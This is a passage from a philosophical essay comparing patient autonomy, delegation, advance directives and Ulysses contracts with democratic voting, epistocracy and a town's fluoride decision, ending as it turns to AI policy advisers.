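Preferences vary within cultures as well as between countries. Alden (2022), in *Family involvement in medical decision making in Europe and the United States*, used data from 2,750 people in five countries and found that the wish for family involvement varied widely within each culture. People with a stronger belief in social hierarchy wanted more of it. According to *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients*, most older Korean and Japanese adults preferred to leave medical decisions to their families. In Belgium, between 71 and 81 per cent of people wanted to lead the decision themselves in three imagined illnesses, and fewer than 3 per cent wanted their family to lead it, according to a summary by Omnicuris (2026), a medical education site.

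The main objection to family authority is that the patient may disagree with her relatives. Xing, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Advance directives*, warn that decisions made by Chinese families may go against the patient's own will. In Pakistan, clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians’ experiences of obtaining informed consent for research and treatment* thought that families mostly got involved for good reasons, but also described a disparity between men and women in the consent process. A patient who has the right to decide can still pass the decision to her family, but if the family has that right, a daughter-in-law who wants a different treatment may have no way of getting it.

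Fan's side can answer that this is not neutral. Once a doctor asks an elderly man whether he would like his children to decide, their role depends on his permission, and the question may embarrass him. These drawbacks are real, but they are small compared with forcing a treatment on someone who does not want it. Doctors can reduce them by asking early and privately, before there is any disagreement that the question could expose.

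### Handing over a decision and taking it back

A patient who says "you choose" may mean that she accepts the treatment her doctor has just recommended, or that she wants the doctor to decide for her. Davies and Parker think such informal delegation invites mistakes. Patients who most need to delegate may also not realise that they can ask.

They therefore propose that a patient should be able to formally appoint her doctor to make a particular decision in her interests. The doctor would have to learn what matters to her, and she could take the decision back at any time. In their terms, she would give up "active" control and keep "conditional" control. For example, she might let an oncologist choose between two courses of chemotherapy while still deciding whether to go home afterwards.

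One worry is that delegating a decision doesn't relieve a patient of the burden if she can always take the decision back. Davies and Parker reply that she still has fewer choices to make and less to blame herself for, because relying on a qualified expert in good faith is not irresponsible. Ingelfinger's case supports their reply, because he felt relieved even though he could have dismissed his doctor at any point. Davies and Parker are more concerned that doctors will push frightened patients into delegating, and that these may be the patients some doctors are already biased against. They suggest that a senior colleague, an ethics board or a friend of the patient should review the appointment of a decision-maker.

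British guidance does not go as far as their proposal. Davies and Parker quote General Medical Council guidance under which nobody else can decide for an adult with capacity. If a patient asks the doctor to decide, the doctor should explain that the patient still needs to understand the options and "what the treatment will involve". In practice, the doctor chooses a specific treatment and the patient then consents to it.

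Disclosure is still necessary because a patient who doesn't want to decide may still want to know. Davies and Parker cite a study that found no correlation between the two desires. A patient who delegates also needs to know that she has done so and that she can change her mind. Davies and Parker leave open how far doctors must keep her informed after that. At a minimum, doctors should tell her if the treatment starts to fail or turns out to carry a serious new risk, because otherwise she won't know she has a reason to take the decision back.

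Eyal, who accepts waivers that a patient can revoke, reports that bioethicists usually disapprove of blanket consent to whatever a doctor thinks appropriate. The doctor would have to guess at the patient's values, and doctors often get these badly wrong. Some delegation is unavoidable, since no consent can specify every detail of a procedure, so the objection is to how much the patient delegates. Broad consent is easier to defend for research on donated blood than for surgery, because the donor undergoes no further procedure. Since 2018, American rules have let people who give blood for one study authorise its use in future research without being asked each time.

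Irrevocable consent meets stronger resistance. Hardly anyone thinks that a volunteer should be able to sign up for a drug trial she can never leave. Mill argued similarly that nobody may sell himself into slavery, because the principle of freedom cannot require that a person be "free not to be free". One can object that a rule against binding oneself is a form of hard paternalism. But someone has to enforce an irrevocable consent, and that means holding down a person who is now saying no. The revocable kind never requires this. (A patient who expects a future illness to distort her judgement has a better reason than most for wanting to bind herself.)

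### Citizens who would leave it to the experts

Many citizens feel about politics the way Schneider's patients feel about medicine. In 2002 the political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse argued that many Americans had little wish to take part in politics and mainly wanted to avoid being exploited by self-interested politicians. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse used the term "stealth democracy" for the system these Americans would be content with, in which impartial people govern quietly and citizens can hold them to account when necessary. Most of the health policy studies reviewed in *Participation preferences of health service users in health care decision‐making* similarly concluded that the public wants officials to consult it but would leave the final decision to others, such as doctors, experts or elected politicians.

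In 2021, before most people had used a capable chatbot, researchers at IE University in Spain asked people about replacing at least some politicians with artificial intelligence. Lechterman reports in *The Perfect Politician* that 51 per cent of Europeans were in favour. Support was above 75 per cent in China, 40 per cent in the United States and 31 per cent in Britain.

Newer surveys have mixed results. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that in three rounds of polling between March and August 2025, people around the world consistently said AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government and Social Media* (2026) describes a survey in which almost 40 per cent said an AI system would weigh people's interests more fairly in a decision affecting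 daily life, while about 31 per cent chose a person. But in an American poll reported by The Washington Times (2025), at least six in ten opposed letting an advanced AI make decisions about policy, the military or human rights.

These results are less contradictory than they look. Someone can think AI would do better than her representatives because she has a very low opinion of them. Americans also seem to trust AI more as an adviser than as a judge of what is right. When YouGov (2026) polled 1,099 Americans in the spring, 47 per cent trusted AI at least a fair amount to provide accurate information, 32 per cent to make unbiased decisions and 23 per cent to make ethical ones.

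Answering a survey does not delegate a decision, even when a large majority gives the same answer. A doctor may not operate on a woman just because 52 per cent of Americans would leave the decision to their doctor, and a government cannot treat a poll as a grant of power. Citizens could delegate a decision by passing a law or voting in a referendum, but that would bind everyone, whereas a patient who leaves her treatment to her doctor gives up only her own choice. If 52 voters out of 100 handed housing policy to a panel of economists or an AI system, it would make policy for the other 48 as well.

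A citizen can delegate her own vote without this problem. If she always votes as an AI system recommends, her neighbours have no more reason to complain than if she followed a newspaper's advice. The physicist César Hidalgo has gone further and proposed that each citizen train a personal bot to negotiate laws with everyone else's. She could retrain her bot if she disliked what it did, but she would still have to obey laws that the other bots had agreed on.

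The existence of dissenters does not rule out handing policy to experts. Ordinary elections also bind people who voted for the losing side, and no parliament could pass a law if dissent were enough to prevent it. But the losers of an election can campaign to reverse the result at the next one. Eyal notes that democracies let citizens delegate many decisions to representatives but do not let them sign away their right to vote. A majority that permanently gave power to an expert body would partly waive that right, for itself and for people who had never agreed to waive it.

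People's wish to avoid making political decisions can therefore justify limited delegation, such as letting a panel set building standards for five years under a law that parliament can repeal. People who voted against the panel would need the same information about its results as those who voted for it, because they are the most likely to ask for the power back.

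## Advance directives and Ulysses contracts

A patient who leaves a decision to her doctor can usually reclaim it later. Some patients want an arrangement they cannot revoke, because they expect an illness to remove or distort their judgement.

The most familiar kind of advance directive is a refusal of treatment that takes effect once the patient lacks capacity, such as Rosa Pindo Mulla's registered refusal of blood. In England and Wales, doctors must follow a valid advance refusal just as they would one spoken at the bedside. A refusal of treatment that might keep the patient alive must be written and witnessed, and must state that it applies even if the patient's life is at risk.

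A Ulysses contract is an advance instruction to override one's later refusal or demand. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release.

In an advance refusal, a patient tells doctors to withhold treatment, whereas in a Ulysses contract, the patient may tell them to use force. This difference affects how easily a patient should be able to cancel each document. Germans can revoke an advance directive without formalities. Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno (2025), in *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*, think this is sensible because someone who cancels a dangerous refusal is only agreeing to care. But a Ulysses contract would be useless if the patient could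 cancel it by saying no during the crisis it was written for.

### A self-binding directive for bipolar disorder

Psychiatrists usually call these contracts self-binding directives. They suit bipolar disorder because patients generally regain capacity between episodes and know from experience what the next one may be like. The ethicist Matthé Scholten explained in a news release from Ruhr University Bochum (2023) that compulsory treatment normally requires a risk of significant harm, and that by the time this risk arises, a patient may already have done social and financial damage she will regret. For example, she might spend a great deal of money during a manic episode.

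The Netherlands has had legislation on self-binding directives since 2008. The current rules are in the *Wet verplichte geestelijke gezondheidszorg* (2018), the law on compulsory mental health care, which took effect in 2020. Anna, a hypothetical woman, stopped sleeping and emptied her savings account in each of her last two episodes.

While she is well, Anna and the clinician responsible for her care write a directive setting out the circumstances in which she must receive compulsory care to prevent serious harm. They also record which care she accepts, how long that care may last, when it must stop, how long the directive remains valid and which relatives to contact. An independent doctor or another approved expert certifies that she can judge her own interests in the matter. Anna, the clinician and the institution's medical director then sign the directive, and the public prosecutor receives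 a copy.

Suppose Anna chose three nights almost without sleep and a day of reckless spending as her triggers, and her sister notices both. Before anyone can lock Anna up under the directive, a psychiatrist who has not treated her in at least a year must examine her, and the prosecutor must apply to a judge, who hears Anna and must rule within three working days. The judge must find that her disorder is causing serious harm, which can be financial, or a considerable risk of it, and that no voluntary or less burdensome care would work. Anna cannot appeal. The first authorisation lasts six months at most, and her own conditions for stopping may end the treatment much sooner.

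The procedure is too slow for many episodes. The prosecutor has up to four weeks to decide whether to apply, but a patient can become seriously ill within days. A mayor can order emergency care for up to three days, but only if serious harm is imminent, the situation Anna hoped to avoid. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a trusted person and the patient's psychiatrist should be able to apply together to a judge, who would decide within 24 hours. Very few Dutch patients have a self-binding directive. *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* (Nauta and Meynen, 2025) praises the law for making the recovery of autonomy an aim of compulsory care, but reports that it has also been called a "bureaucratic monster".

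Patients elsewhere have less power to bind themselves. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023), which compares three countries, reports that German patients cannot order their own compulsory treatment under conditions they choose. A patient in England can ask in advance for an assessment under the Mental Health Act, but her request does not replace the usual decision by two doctors and a social worker.

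### Margo's two sets of wishes

Both kinds of directive assume that what a person wanted earlier can outweigh what she wants now. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended this assumption in *Life's Dominion* (1993) with the example of Margo, a woman with advanced dementia. A medical student who knew her called her "one of the happiest people I have known" (Bae, 2018, *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients*). Dworkin asks readers to imagine that Margo, a real patient, had signed a directive years earlier refusing everything except palliative care if she developed dementia. Shelton and Geppert (2024), in *Advance directives in dementia care*, ask what should happen if she gets pneumonia that antibiotics would easily cure.

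Dworkin distinguishes experiential interests, such as pleasure and comfort, from critical interests, which concern whether a person's life as a whole goes well by their own standards. Margo still enjoys her days, but she can no longer form or revise a view of her whole life. Her directive therefore records the only considered view she has, and Dworkin argues that treating her pneumonia would violate her autonomy. He concedes that people might have other good reasons to treat her.

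His argument holds only if Margo is the same person who signed the directive. Some philosophers hold that personal identity depends on connections of memory and personality, so severe dementia leaves a new person in place of the old one. If they are right, the directive has no more authority over Margo than a stranger's would. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin replies that personal identity survives dementia.

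The law professor Rebecca Dresser objects to Dworkin's view even if Margo is the same person. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she argues that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy and take part in her life. Healthy people often know little about living with dementia and may expect it to be worse than it is. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), Dresser adds that society has a duty to protect the interests of people with disabilities, which include Margo's present interests. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska questions Dworkin's picture of dementia, because many patients with Alzheimer's disease can still value things, such as helping others, rather than merely want them.

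Dresser has the better argument about the antibiotics, at least if Margo wrote her directive without considering that she might later be happy. Following it would end a life she enjoys for the sake of standards she no longer remembers. But if doctors ignored every directive once a patient seemed content, people who dread dementia could not rely on one. A refusal that included the words "even if I appear to be happy" would be much harder to set aside. Software that predicts patients' preferences could not settle the dispute, because someone would have to decide whether it should predict the choice of the earlier Margo or the present one.

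Anna's case is easier. She will probably recover, and can then say whether her directive was right and change it if it wasn't. If it was wrong, she will have lost some weeks of freedom, whereas Margo would have lost her life.

### What patients think and what trials have found

In late 2017 the charity Bipolar UK sent a survey to the 20,134 people on its mailing list. Of the 932 people with bipolar disorder who completed it, 77 per cent favoured making an advance care plan binding even if its author no longer agreed with it during an episode. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) analysed the reasons 565 of them gave in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*. Of the 463 supporters in this group, 89 per cent said illness distorted their thinking. One supporter, who already let staff detain her if necessary, wrote, "It gives back the power to me."

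Among the 65 opponents, 40 per cent thought that people's wishes are still valid when they are unwell. One wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human." Another enjoyed mania, found it productive and feared that a psychiatrist would press for hospital treatment anyway.

The figure of 77 per cent may well be too high. Fewer than 6 per cent of the people on the list completed a questionnaire, and the question began with the statement that some people think self-binding is a good idea. It also covered the whole care plan, which could contain refusals as well as consent to force. But 36 per cent of supporters had been detained at least once, compared with 25 per cent of opponents, so supporters did not favour binding plans simply because they had never experienced compulsion.

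The best evidence on outcomes concerns ordinary psychiatric advance directives, which record a patient's preferences without authorising force. In *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission*, Tinland, Loubière and colleagues (2022) studied 394 French adults with schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder. All had been hospitalised involuntarily in the previous year. Half were offered a peer worker's help with a directive, and the other half received usual care. Peer workers had personal experience of mental illness and training in supporting others.

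| Over twelve months | Offered help with a directive | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Completed a directive | 54.6% | 7.1% |
| Had a compulsory admission | 27.0% | 39.9% |
| Had any psychiatric admission | 35.7% | 39.9% |

Offering help prevented a compulsory admission for about one patient in eight. The difference in total admissions could have been due to chance, so the main effect was probably that more patients agreed to go into hospital. Only 29 of the 196 patients offered help used a directive in a crisis, which suggests that talking to a peer worker accounted for some of the benefit.

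Other trials have had mixed results. Tinland and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of five trials in which advance statements reduced the risk of compulsory admission by 25 per cent. In Britain, a small 2004 trial of jointly written crisis plans found a large reduction, but a 2013 trial with 569 patients found almost none. The French result is a good reason to offer patients help with ordinary directives, but it doesn't show whether binding oneself to compulsory treatment works.

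### Authority that the patient grants

A psychiatrist who treats Anna under her directive relies on Anna's own decisions as well as on expertise. Anna decided which harms mattered to her, what should count as a warning and when treatment must stop. The psychiatrist uses knowledge of drugs to help carry out a plan that Anna chose, so the expert/boss fallacy does not arise in its simple form. But Anna's consent is only part of the justification, because the judge must also find that she meets the ordinary legal criteria for compulsory care.

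Experts regain some power when someone has to decide whether a trigger has occurred. One patient told van Melle and colleagues that her directive allowed "a bit of excitement", which is hard to distinguish from the start of an episode. Another patient's sister warned the clinic that the patient was becoming ill. Staff replied that they had seen her the day before and nothing was wrong, but within a few weeks the sister had clearly been right. Precise triggers such as lost sleep reduce these disputes, though they may miss an episode that begins differently.

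Early triggers create another problem, because the patient may still have capacity when they occur. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* points out that these contracts are often meant to apply when the patient is probably still legally competent. Forcing treatment on her would then override a competent refusal. If doctors wait until she loses capacity, they avoid this objection but may lose most of the benefit of acting early.

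Patients also change their minds while they are well. Anna might find a better drug, or come to think that her milder episodes are worth having, and forget to update her directive. Under Dutch law she must follow the same procedure to withdraw a directive as to make one, including the certificate of capacity and all three signatures. This stops her from withdrawing it while she is manic. Read literally, the rule also lets a clinician block her withdrawal when she is well by not signing. A better rule would let her cancel the directive alone once an independent doctor has confirmed her capacity.

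Finally, she may not have signed freely. Scholten and colleagues found that patients and professionals rarely shared philosophers' doubts about personal identity but worried about pressure from relatives and clinicians. A patient about to leave hospital may sign because her psychiatrist seems to expect it, or because her husband is tired of paying her debts. A peer worker with no stake in the result could talk to her alone before she signs.

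### Ulysses and the constitution

The social theorist Jon Elster made the comparison with politics famous in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). People who expect to act irrationally can restrict their later options, and Elster suggested that societies do something similar with constitutions. On this view, a country that requires a two-thirds majority to abolish free speech is protecting itself against a future panic.

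Elster later doubted much of this. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he accepted that constitution-makers often try to bind other people, such as their political opponents, rather than themselves. A society also doesn't have a single will. Ulysses had a crew to hold him to his instructions, but a country usually has nobody outside it to enforce its constitution.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron pressed the objection further in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). A constitution binds citizens who opposed it and later generations who had no say in it. Those who want to change it may have thought about rights and reached a different conclusion, so it is unfair to compare them to a man under the Sirens' spell. Waldron also noted that judges have to interpret a constitution, whereas a rope holds a person mechanically. Citizens who adopt a constitution are therefore partly submitting to other people's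 judgement, as Anna does when a clinician interprets her triggers.

Defenders of constitutions have a good reply when a rule that binds later generations also preserves their power to choose. A requirement to hold elections every five years does this, and rules that protect free speech or the right to vote may do the same. The reply is much harder to make for a rule that takes decisions away from later generations.

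### A vote to follow an adviser for ever

Suppose a country holds a referendum on whether to bind its government irrevocably to the policy advice of a particular expert body or AI system. The adviser has an excellent record, and 60 per cent vote in favour. Supporters say that short-term benefits tempt voters as the Sirens tempted Ulysses, and that investors and other countries will trust the policy only if nobody can reverse it.

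Anna's directive binds only Anna, whereas the referendum binds its opponents and, in time, people who never voted on it. After thirty years, perhaps half of the electorate will be new voters. If supporters and opponents have died at the same rate, only 30 per cent of the people living under the arrangement will have voted for it.

The referendum also lacks most of the protections in Anna's directive. An independent doctor certifies that Anna has capacity when she signs, and a judge hears her before anyone treats her by force. Her directive expires, and it states when treatment must stop. Ulysses, too, expected his crew to untie him once they had passed the Sirens. But a permanent commitment to an adviser continues even if the adviser becomes less accurate or comes under the control of someone with different aims.

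A change in public opinion is not evidence of incapacity. Voters may turn against the adviser because of a passing panic, or because they have seen the results of its policies and dislike them. Somebody would have to decide which it was, and if the adviser did so, it would be judging complaints about itself.

Countries can protect a policy from sudden panics without making it permanent. For example, a law could require two votes a year apart to dismiss the adviser, and expire after ten years unless parliament renewed it. Investors would trust this less than an irrevocable promise, but voters who had changed their minds for good would have to wait only a year.

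## Why a vote differs from a refusal of treatment

When C refused dialysis, she decided what would happen to her own body. A citizen who votes on a tax or a speed limit helps decide what happens to everyone else too, including people who voted the other way. This is the main objection to extending the patient's rights to politics. It is easy to let people reject good advice for a bad reason, or no reason, when they bear most of the consequences themselves, but much harder when other people do.

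Philosophers distinguish self-regarding choices, which chiefly affect the chooser, from other-regarding ones, which harm other people or limit their freedom. The definition includes freedom because people can wrong others without harming them. Someone who naps in a stranger's empty house may do no damage, but the owner can still object. Few choices affect the chooser alone. C's refusal left her daughters without a mother, but it gave her no power over how they lived. A vote does give people power over others, and in that respect a voter is more like a surgeon, who must train for years before operating, than a patient, who has to meet very few requirements to refuse an operation.

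Medical ethics requires informed consent from patients, yet a voter need not even know who the other candidate is, as Zwolinski observes in *Medical vs. Democratic Consent*. Political decisions authorise force and mainly affect other people, so one might expect the standard for voters to be higher.

The duty to inform falls on doctors and protects patients, who can refuse an operation without knowing anything about it. The political counterpart would be a duty on governments and candidates to tell voters the truth, which would not exclude anybody from voting. A vote is also a poor example of consent. Signing a consent form gives a surgeon permission to operate, but people who vote against a tax still have to pay it if they lose. The rules for valid consent therefore can't settle who should have a vote, and they don't justify giving an ignorant person power over anyone else.

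### The incompetent jury

Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, describes three juries that each convict a defendant. The first pays no attention to the trial, the second relies on conspiracy theories, and the third convicts the defendant for being Muslim. All three later admit how they reached their verdicts. Brennan thinks the defendant has no duty to accept such a verdict and that the state has no right to enforce it.

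He concludes that defendants have a right to a competent jury, and bases this on what he calls the competence principle. Under this principle, it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or to alter their prospects significantly, because of a decision by an incompetent or morally unreasonable body. It is also unjust if a generally competent body makes that particular decision incompetently.

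Under this principle, a correct answer does not excuse a bad method. Brennan imagines that his doctor consults a witch doctor about his bronchitis. The witch doctor tosses alphabet soup into burning fat and reads the name of a drug in the letters, and the doctor prescribes it. The doctor has wronged Brennan even if it happens to be the right drug.

Governments also impose important decisions by force, and in a democracy voters choose who governs, so Brennan applies the principle to voters. If most voters choose a candidate at random, from wishful thinking or out of racism, they impose a ruler on innocent people, including better-informed voters, children and resident foreigners. Each voter has only a tiny share of this power, but Brennan thinks even that needs a justification.

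Brennan agrees with Estlund that it is a fallacy, the expert/boss fallacy, to infer that someone who knows best is entitled to rule. He relies instead on an "anti-authority tenet", which holds that some citizens' ignorance, incompetence or moral unreasonableness about politics justifies not giving them political authority over others. Similarly, a person's inability to operate safely is a good reason to bar them from performing surgery, but it does not follow that skilled surgeons may operate on anyone they like.

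Brennan's main proposal is a voter exam. He concedes that it would exclude some competent people, such as a woman who knows nothing about the candidates but sensibly follows her well-informed sister. Reasonable people would also disagree about where to draw the line, so he accepts for the sake of argument that an exam would fail Estlund's acceptability requirement. But he thinks the voting age fails it too, because some seventeen-year-olds are more competent than some adults, and he doesn't consider the voting age a terrible injustice. In his view, a good exam would be about as unjust as a voting age, while universal suffrage is about as unjust as knowingly enforcing the verdicts of bad juries. He admits that nobody knows how well exams would work, and suggests trying them first in one American state.

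### Objections to the jury comparison

The anti-authority tenet avoids the expert/boss fallacy, but taking votes away from some people changes the position of those who keep theirs. If 40 of 100 citizens fail the exam, each of the other 60 goes from a hundredth of the power to a sixtieth, and they now rule 40 people who have no power over them. Brennan defended the tenet in the comments on an Econlib blog post (2011), saying that on its own it does not give anyone power. Another reader objected that deciding who is competent is itself a power. Brennan is right about the tenet, but somebody still has to make laws for the 40. The other 60 need a justification for doing so, and they cannot simply say that they know better. Under universal suffrage, they could at least say that the 40 had an equal vote.

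In *Against Democracy Epistocracy*, Munn makes the related objection that excluding incompetent voters takes away their control over their own lives, which is the same harm they are supposed to do to others. Munn adds that any electorate exposes people to some risk, so Brennan has to show that the risk from incompetent voters is undue. A different voting system, such as proportional representation, might reduce the risk without excluding anyone.

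In *Against Epistocracy*, Moraro (2018) raises four objections to Brennan's argument. Probably the most important is that Brennan confuses competence with trustworthiness. A jury of excellent lawyers could pass any test of competence, but no defendant would want them if they stood to inherit the defendant's house. Well-educated voters may likewise understand a tax law perfectly and vote for the version that suits them. Moraro also argues that epistocracy may not reduce people's exposure to undue risk, and that bad voting does not affect all citizens equally. The fourth objection, that Brennan's argument supports paternalism, seems weaker, because Brennan wants to protect people from other voters, not from themselves.

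*Against Epistocracy* questions whether experts' mistakes would be less damaging than voters'. Social scientists often disagree, and people who know more about politics tend to be more dogmatic. *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* argues that people should take part in discussions of their own interests even if they are not the best judges of them. For example, a patient who doesn't understand her prognosis can still tell the doctor where it hurts.

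Courts also try to keep anyone with a stake in the verdict off the jury, but an election that excluded everyone with a stake in the result would have hardly any voters. Brennan's jurors admit that they decided badly, whereas a voter exam has to predict how people will decide. Citizens may still have a claim to competent government, but it can be met without taking away votes. Brennan himself mentions using a constitution to remove more decisions from majority control.

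### Estlund on ruling one another

Estlund (2019), in *Epistocratic Paternalism*, considers whether incompetence could ever justify rule by the wise. He defines paternalism broadly, as interference meant to prevent a person's mistakes, whether those mistakes are immoral or merely bad for that person. People have a right against such interference in their self-regarding choices, even when it would improve them. But interference is sometimes justified if someone's competence is below some threshold, as with young children, and another person could prevent sufficiently serious errors by taking over. Estlund calls this a competence gap. A difference in ability is not enough by itself, so a very wise woman may not run her fairly sensible neighbour's life.

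Many democrats would say that a people has a right to govern itself, much as a patient has a right to decide about her own body. Estlund does not think this is enough to rule out epistocracy. Even if a nation were a single agent that governed itself, its individual members would not be governing themselves. A voter who loses has to obey other people, and a voter who wins mostly does too. Estlund points out that a right to be subject only to one's own will "would also be a right against democracy".

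On Estlund's account, democratic subjection is symmetrical, because all citizens have legal power over one another. He suggests that people may have a right against asymmetrical subjection, in which some hold legal power over others who lack it in return. That could explain why a democratic law may bind people who voted against it, while a law made by a panel of the wise may not.

He distinguishes power over a result from power over people. If a town votes on street names, each resident has some influence over the names but arguably no power over the neighbours. If it votes on a speed limit, the police will enforce the result against drivers who opposed it. Unequal votes on a speed limit would therefore raise a further problem, because some residents would have more power over others than those others had over them.

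The right against asymmetrical subjection may also depend on a person's competence. Hardly anyone thinks six-year-olds should vote, presumably because they would do it badly. Democracies therefore accept some threshold of competence, and Estlund asks why the conventional threshold is justified but a much higher one is not. The patient's right to refuse treatment doesn't answer his question. That right is strong because it concerns the patient's own life, whereas a vote is a share in ruling other people, and anyone's claim to that is much weaker.

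Estlund thinks democrats have a possible reply. A law that makes drivers wear seat belts is paternalistic, but it does not subject them asymmetrically if they have an equal vote. Paternalism is sometimes justified, but it does not follow that unequal political power is. The right against asymmetrical subjection might be harder to override than the right against paternalism.

Estlund leaves open whether it really is, how large a competence gap would have to be to override it, and why the threshold for voting should stay where it is. If epistocracy would produce much more just laws, someone has to explain why political equality is worth the injustice, and he admits that this challenge also applies to his own acceptability requirement. Democrats could argue that equality matters more than better decisions, or that democracy produces good enough decisions to narrow the gap. Estlund doubts that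 the appeal to equality will succeed without an argument that democracy produces reasonably good decisions.

One reason to keep the threshold for voting low is that nearly every adult can then meet it. Children only have to grow up to meet it, so over a lifetime most people rule and are ruled on similar terms. A higher threshold would exclude some adults for life. Brennan replies that in general anyone could pass an exam with enough effort, but some people would probably keep failing.

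### A town decides about fluoride

Suppose a town of 8,000 adults has to decide whether to add fluoride to its water to prevent tooth decay. The houses share one network of pipes, so either all of them get fluoridated water or none do.

If the town followed the rule for surgery, it would need every adult's consent to fluoridate the water. Even if each of the 8,000 adults had a 99.9 per cent chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that all would agree would be 0.999<sup>8000</sup>, or about one in 3,000. One person's refusal would keep fluoride out of everyone's water. If 60 per cent of the adults wanted fluoride, a majority vote would overrule 3,200 people, while a single veto would overrule 4,800.

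A town therefore cannot require every resident's consent before fluoridating its water, although a resident who objects has a reasonable argument that it should. Patients may refuse a treatment but not demand one, and she is refusing fluoride while her neighbours are demanding it. They could also get it from toothpaste. But a patient who refuses surgery does not stop other patients from having it, whereas this resident would stop her neighbours from getting something the town is willing to provide. The same veto would let her stop the town from adding chlorine to kill bacteria.

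The argument from consent is nevertheless popular in American politics. Governor Ron DeSantis called fluoridation "forced medication" when he signed Florida's ban, according to WLRN's *Gov. Ron DeSantis signs measure banning fluoride in Florida tap water* (2025). Utah's ban two months earlier also took away a choice, because communities there could previously vote on fluoridation, according to ASDWA's *Utah Becomes First State to Ban Fluoridation in Drinking Water* (2025). Other states were considering similar bans in August 2026, according to the dental health organisation CareQuest's *2026 community water fluoridation policy state legislative activity* (2026).

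At least a dozen states, by contrast, required larger communities to fluoridate, according to Stateline's *Fluoride in public water has slashed tooth decay*. Kentucky was one, but its lawmakers considered making fluoridation optional in 2026 (Ramlagan, 2026, *Kentucky’s rural counties would be affected by fluoride-optional bill*). In other places the decision is local. The council of Two Rivers, Wisconsin, voted 7–2 in September 2026 to stop adding fluoride, and supporters of the change said the city should not force it on residents (Charniak, 2026, *Two Rivers City Council votes 7-2 to end fluoride*).

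State bans and state mandates both take the decision away from towns. Symmetrical subjection does not settle whether the town or the state should decide, because residents can vote in both town and state elections. There is a good case for leaving the decision to the town, since a town's decision affects only the people who use its water.

The American Dental Association cites a federal estimate that fluoridation reduces tooth decay by 25 per cent, according to ADA News' *Florida second state to ban community water fluoridation*. The benefit is probably smaller where most people already use fluoride toothpaste. Critics worry mainly about children's intelligence. A federal district judge found that fluoride posed an unreasonable risk to health even at the recommended 0.7 milligrams per litre, and ordered the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to act. In May 2026 the Ninth Circuit appeals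 court set that decision aside in *Food & Water Watch v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), because the judge had insisted on evidence that both sides had agreed not to present. It did not address the science, according to E&E News' *Court overturns landmark fluoride ruling, sides with EPA*. It told the judge to decide again using only the evidence from the first trial. In August the campaign group Food & Water Watch (2026) asked the US Supreme Court for more time to seek a review. The EPA is also preparing a new assessment of fluoride's health risks, according to Water Online's *EPA Hits Key Milestone In Expedited Review Of Fluoride*.

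Two recent studies of fluoridated water and cognition are reassuring. *Tracking 10,317 members of Wisconsin's high school class of 1957* (Brown, 2026) reports that members who grew up with fluoridated water did no worse on IQ tests at 16, once researchers allowed for family background, and had no weaker thinking skills later in life. But they were born around 1939, and American cities began adding fluoride in 1945, so the study provides little evidence about the effects of added fluoride before birth or in infancy. A Trinity College Dublin study found no link between lifetime exposure and poorer cognitive function in older adults, according to *Study finds no link between water fluoridation and cognitive decline* (GDPUK, 2026).

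If the town let its dentists decide, it would probably get fluoride. Dentists can estimate how many cavities fluoride would prevent, but they are not specialists in brain development. They also can't learn from their training how to weigh a poor child's toothache against an objector's wish for unfluoridated water. Residents who disliked the decision would have no way to reverse it, though this would be much less of a problem if an elected council appointed a dental board and could dismiss it.

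Exempting people from fluoridated water is harder than exempting them from a vaccine, which each person receives separately. The town could pay for filters that remove fluoride. If 100 households asked for one and each cost $200, the bill would be $20,000, or $2.50 per adult. Utah's law instead keeps fluoride out of the water but lets pharmacists prescribe it, according to MultiState. This restores individual consent, but a child benefits only if a parent gets the prescription. AP's *Utah bans fluoride in public drinking water, a first in the US* reported that dentists and health organisations warned the ban would disproportionately affect low-income communities.

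A town vote with free filters for objectors is probably the best of these arrangements. Objectors could avoid the fluoride, though with some inconvenience, and voters could change their minds if the evidence changed.

### Whether a voter is like a parent

Much of the argument about fluoride is about its effects on the teeth and brains of children, who can't vote. In this respect, a voter is more like a parent deciding for a child than a patient deciding for herself. An example of such a parent is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion for her baby.

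The comparison supports asking more of voters than of patients. A patient may refuse treatment for no reason, but someone voting on what other people's children will drink ought to consider the evidence. Councils should publish that evidence, and courts should be able to block a decision that would seriously harm people who could not vote on it, including children, foreign residents and future generations.

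The comparison with parenting gives less support to voter exams, because the state does not make people pass an exam before they raise children. The state usually lets parents decide and intervenes when a particular decision puts a child in danger. The political equivalent is to have courts review dangerous laws, not to test every voter in advance.

The comparison with parents fails when the people affected are other adults. Unlike a young child, they can decide for themselves what they want, and they have votes of their own. If a woman votes against fluoride, her neighbour can vote for it, try to persuade her and campaign for another vote next year, whereas a baby whose parents refuse a transfusion has no way to oppose their decision. Epistocracy would make politics more like parenthood, because those who passed the exam would decide for adults who could not vote against them.

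## Citizens and accurate policy advice from AI

The town that had to decide about fluoride could not be sure how fluoride would affect its children. Suppose an AI system could forecast the effects of fluoride, taxes and housing laws better than any council or parliament. Voters who ignored it would often make mistakes that harmed their neighbours as well as themselves. This harm may seem a reason to give the system power over voters, but an argument for giving it one kind of power may not support giving it another.

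### One carbon tax and four roles

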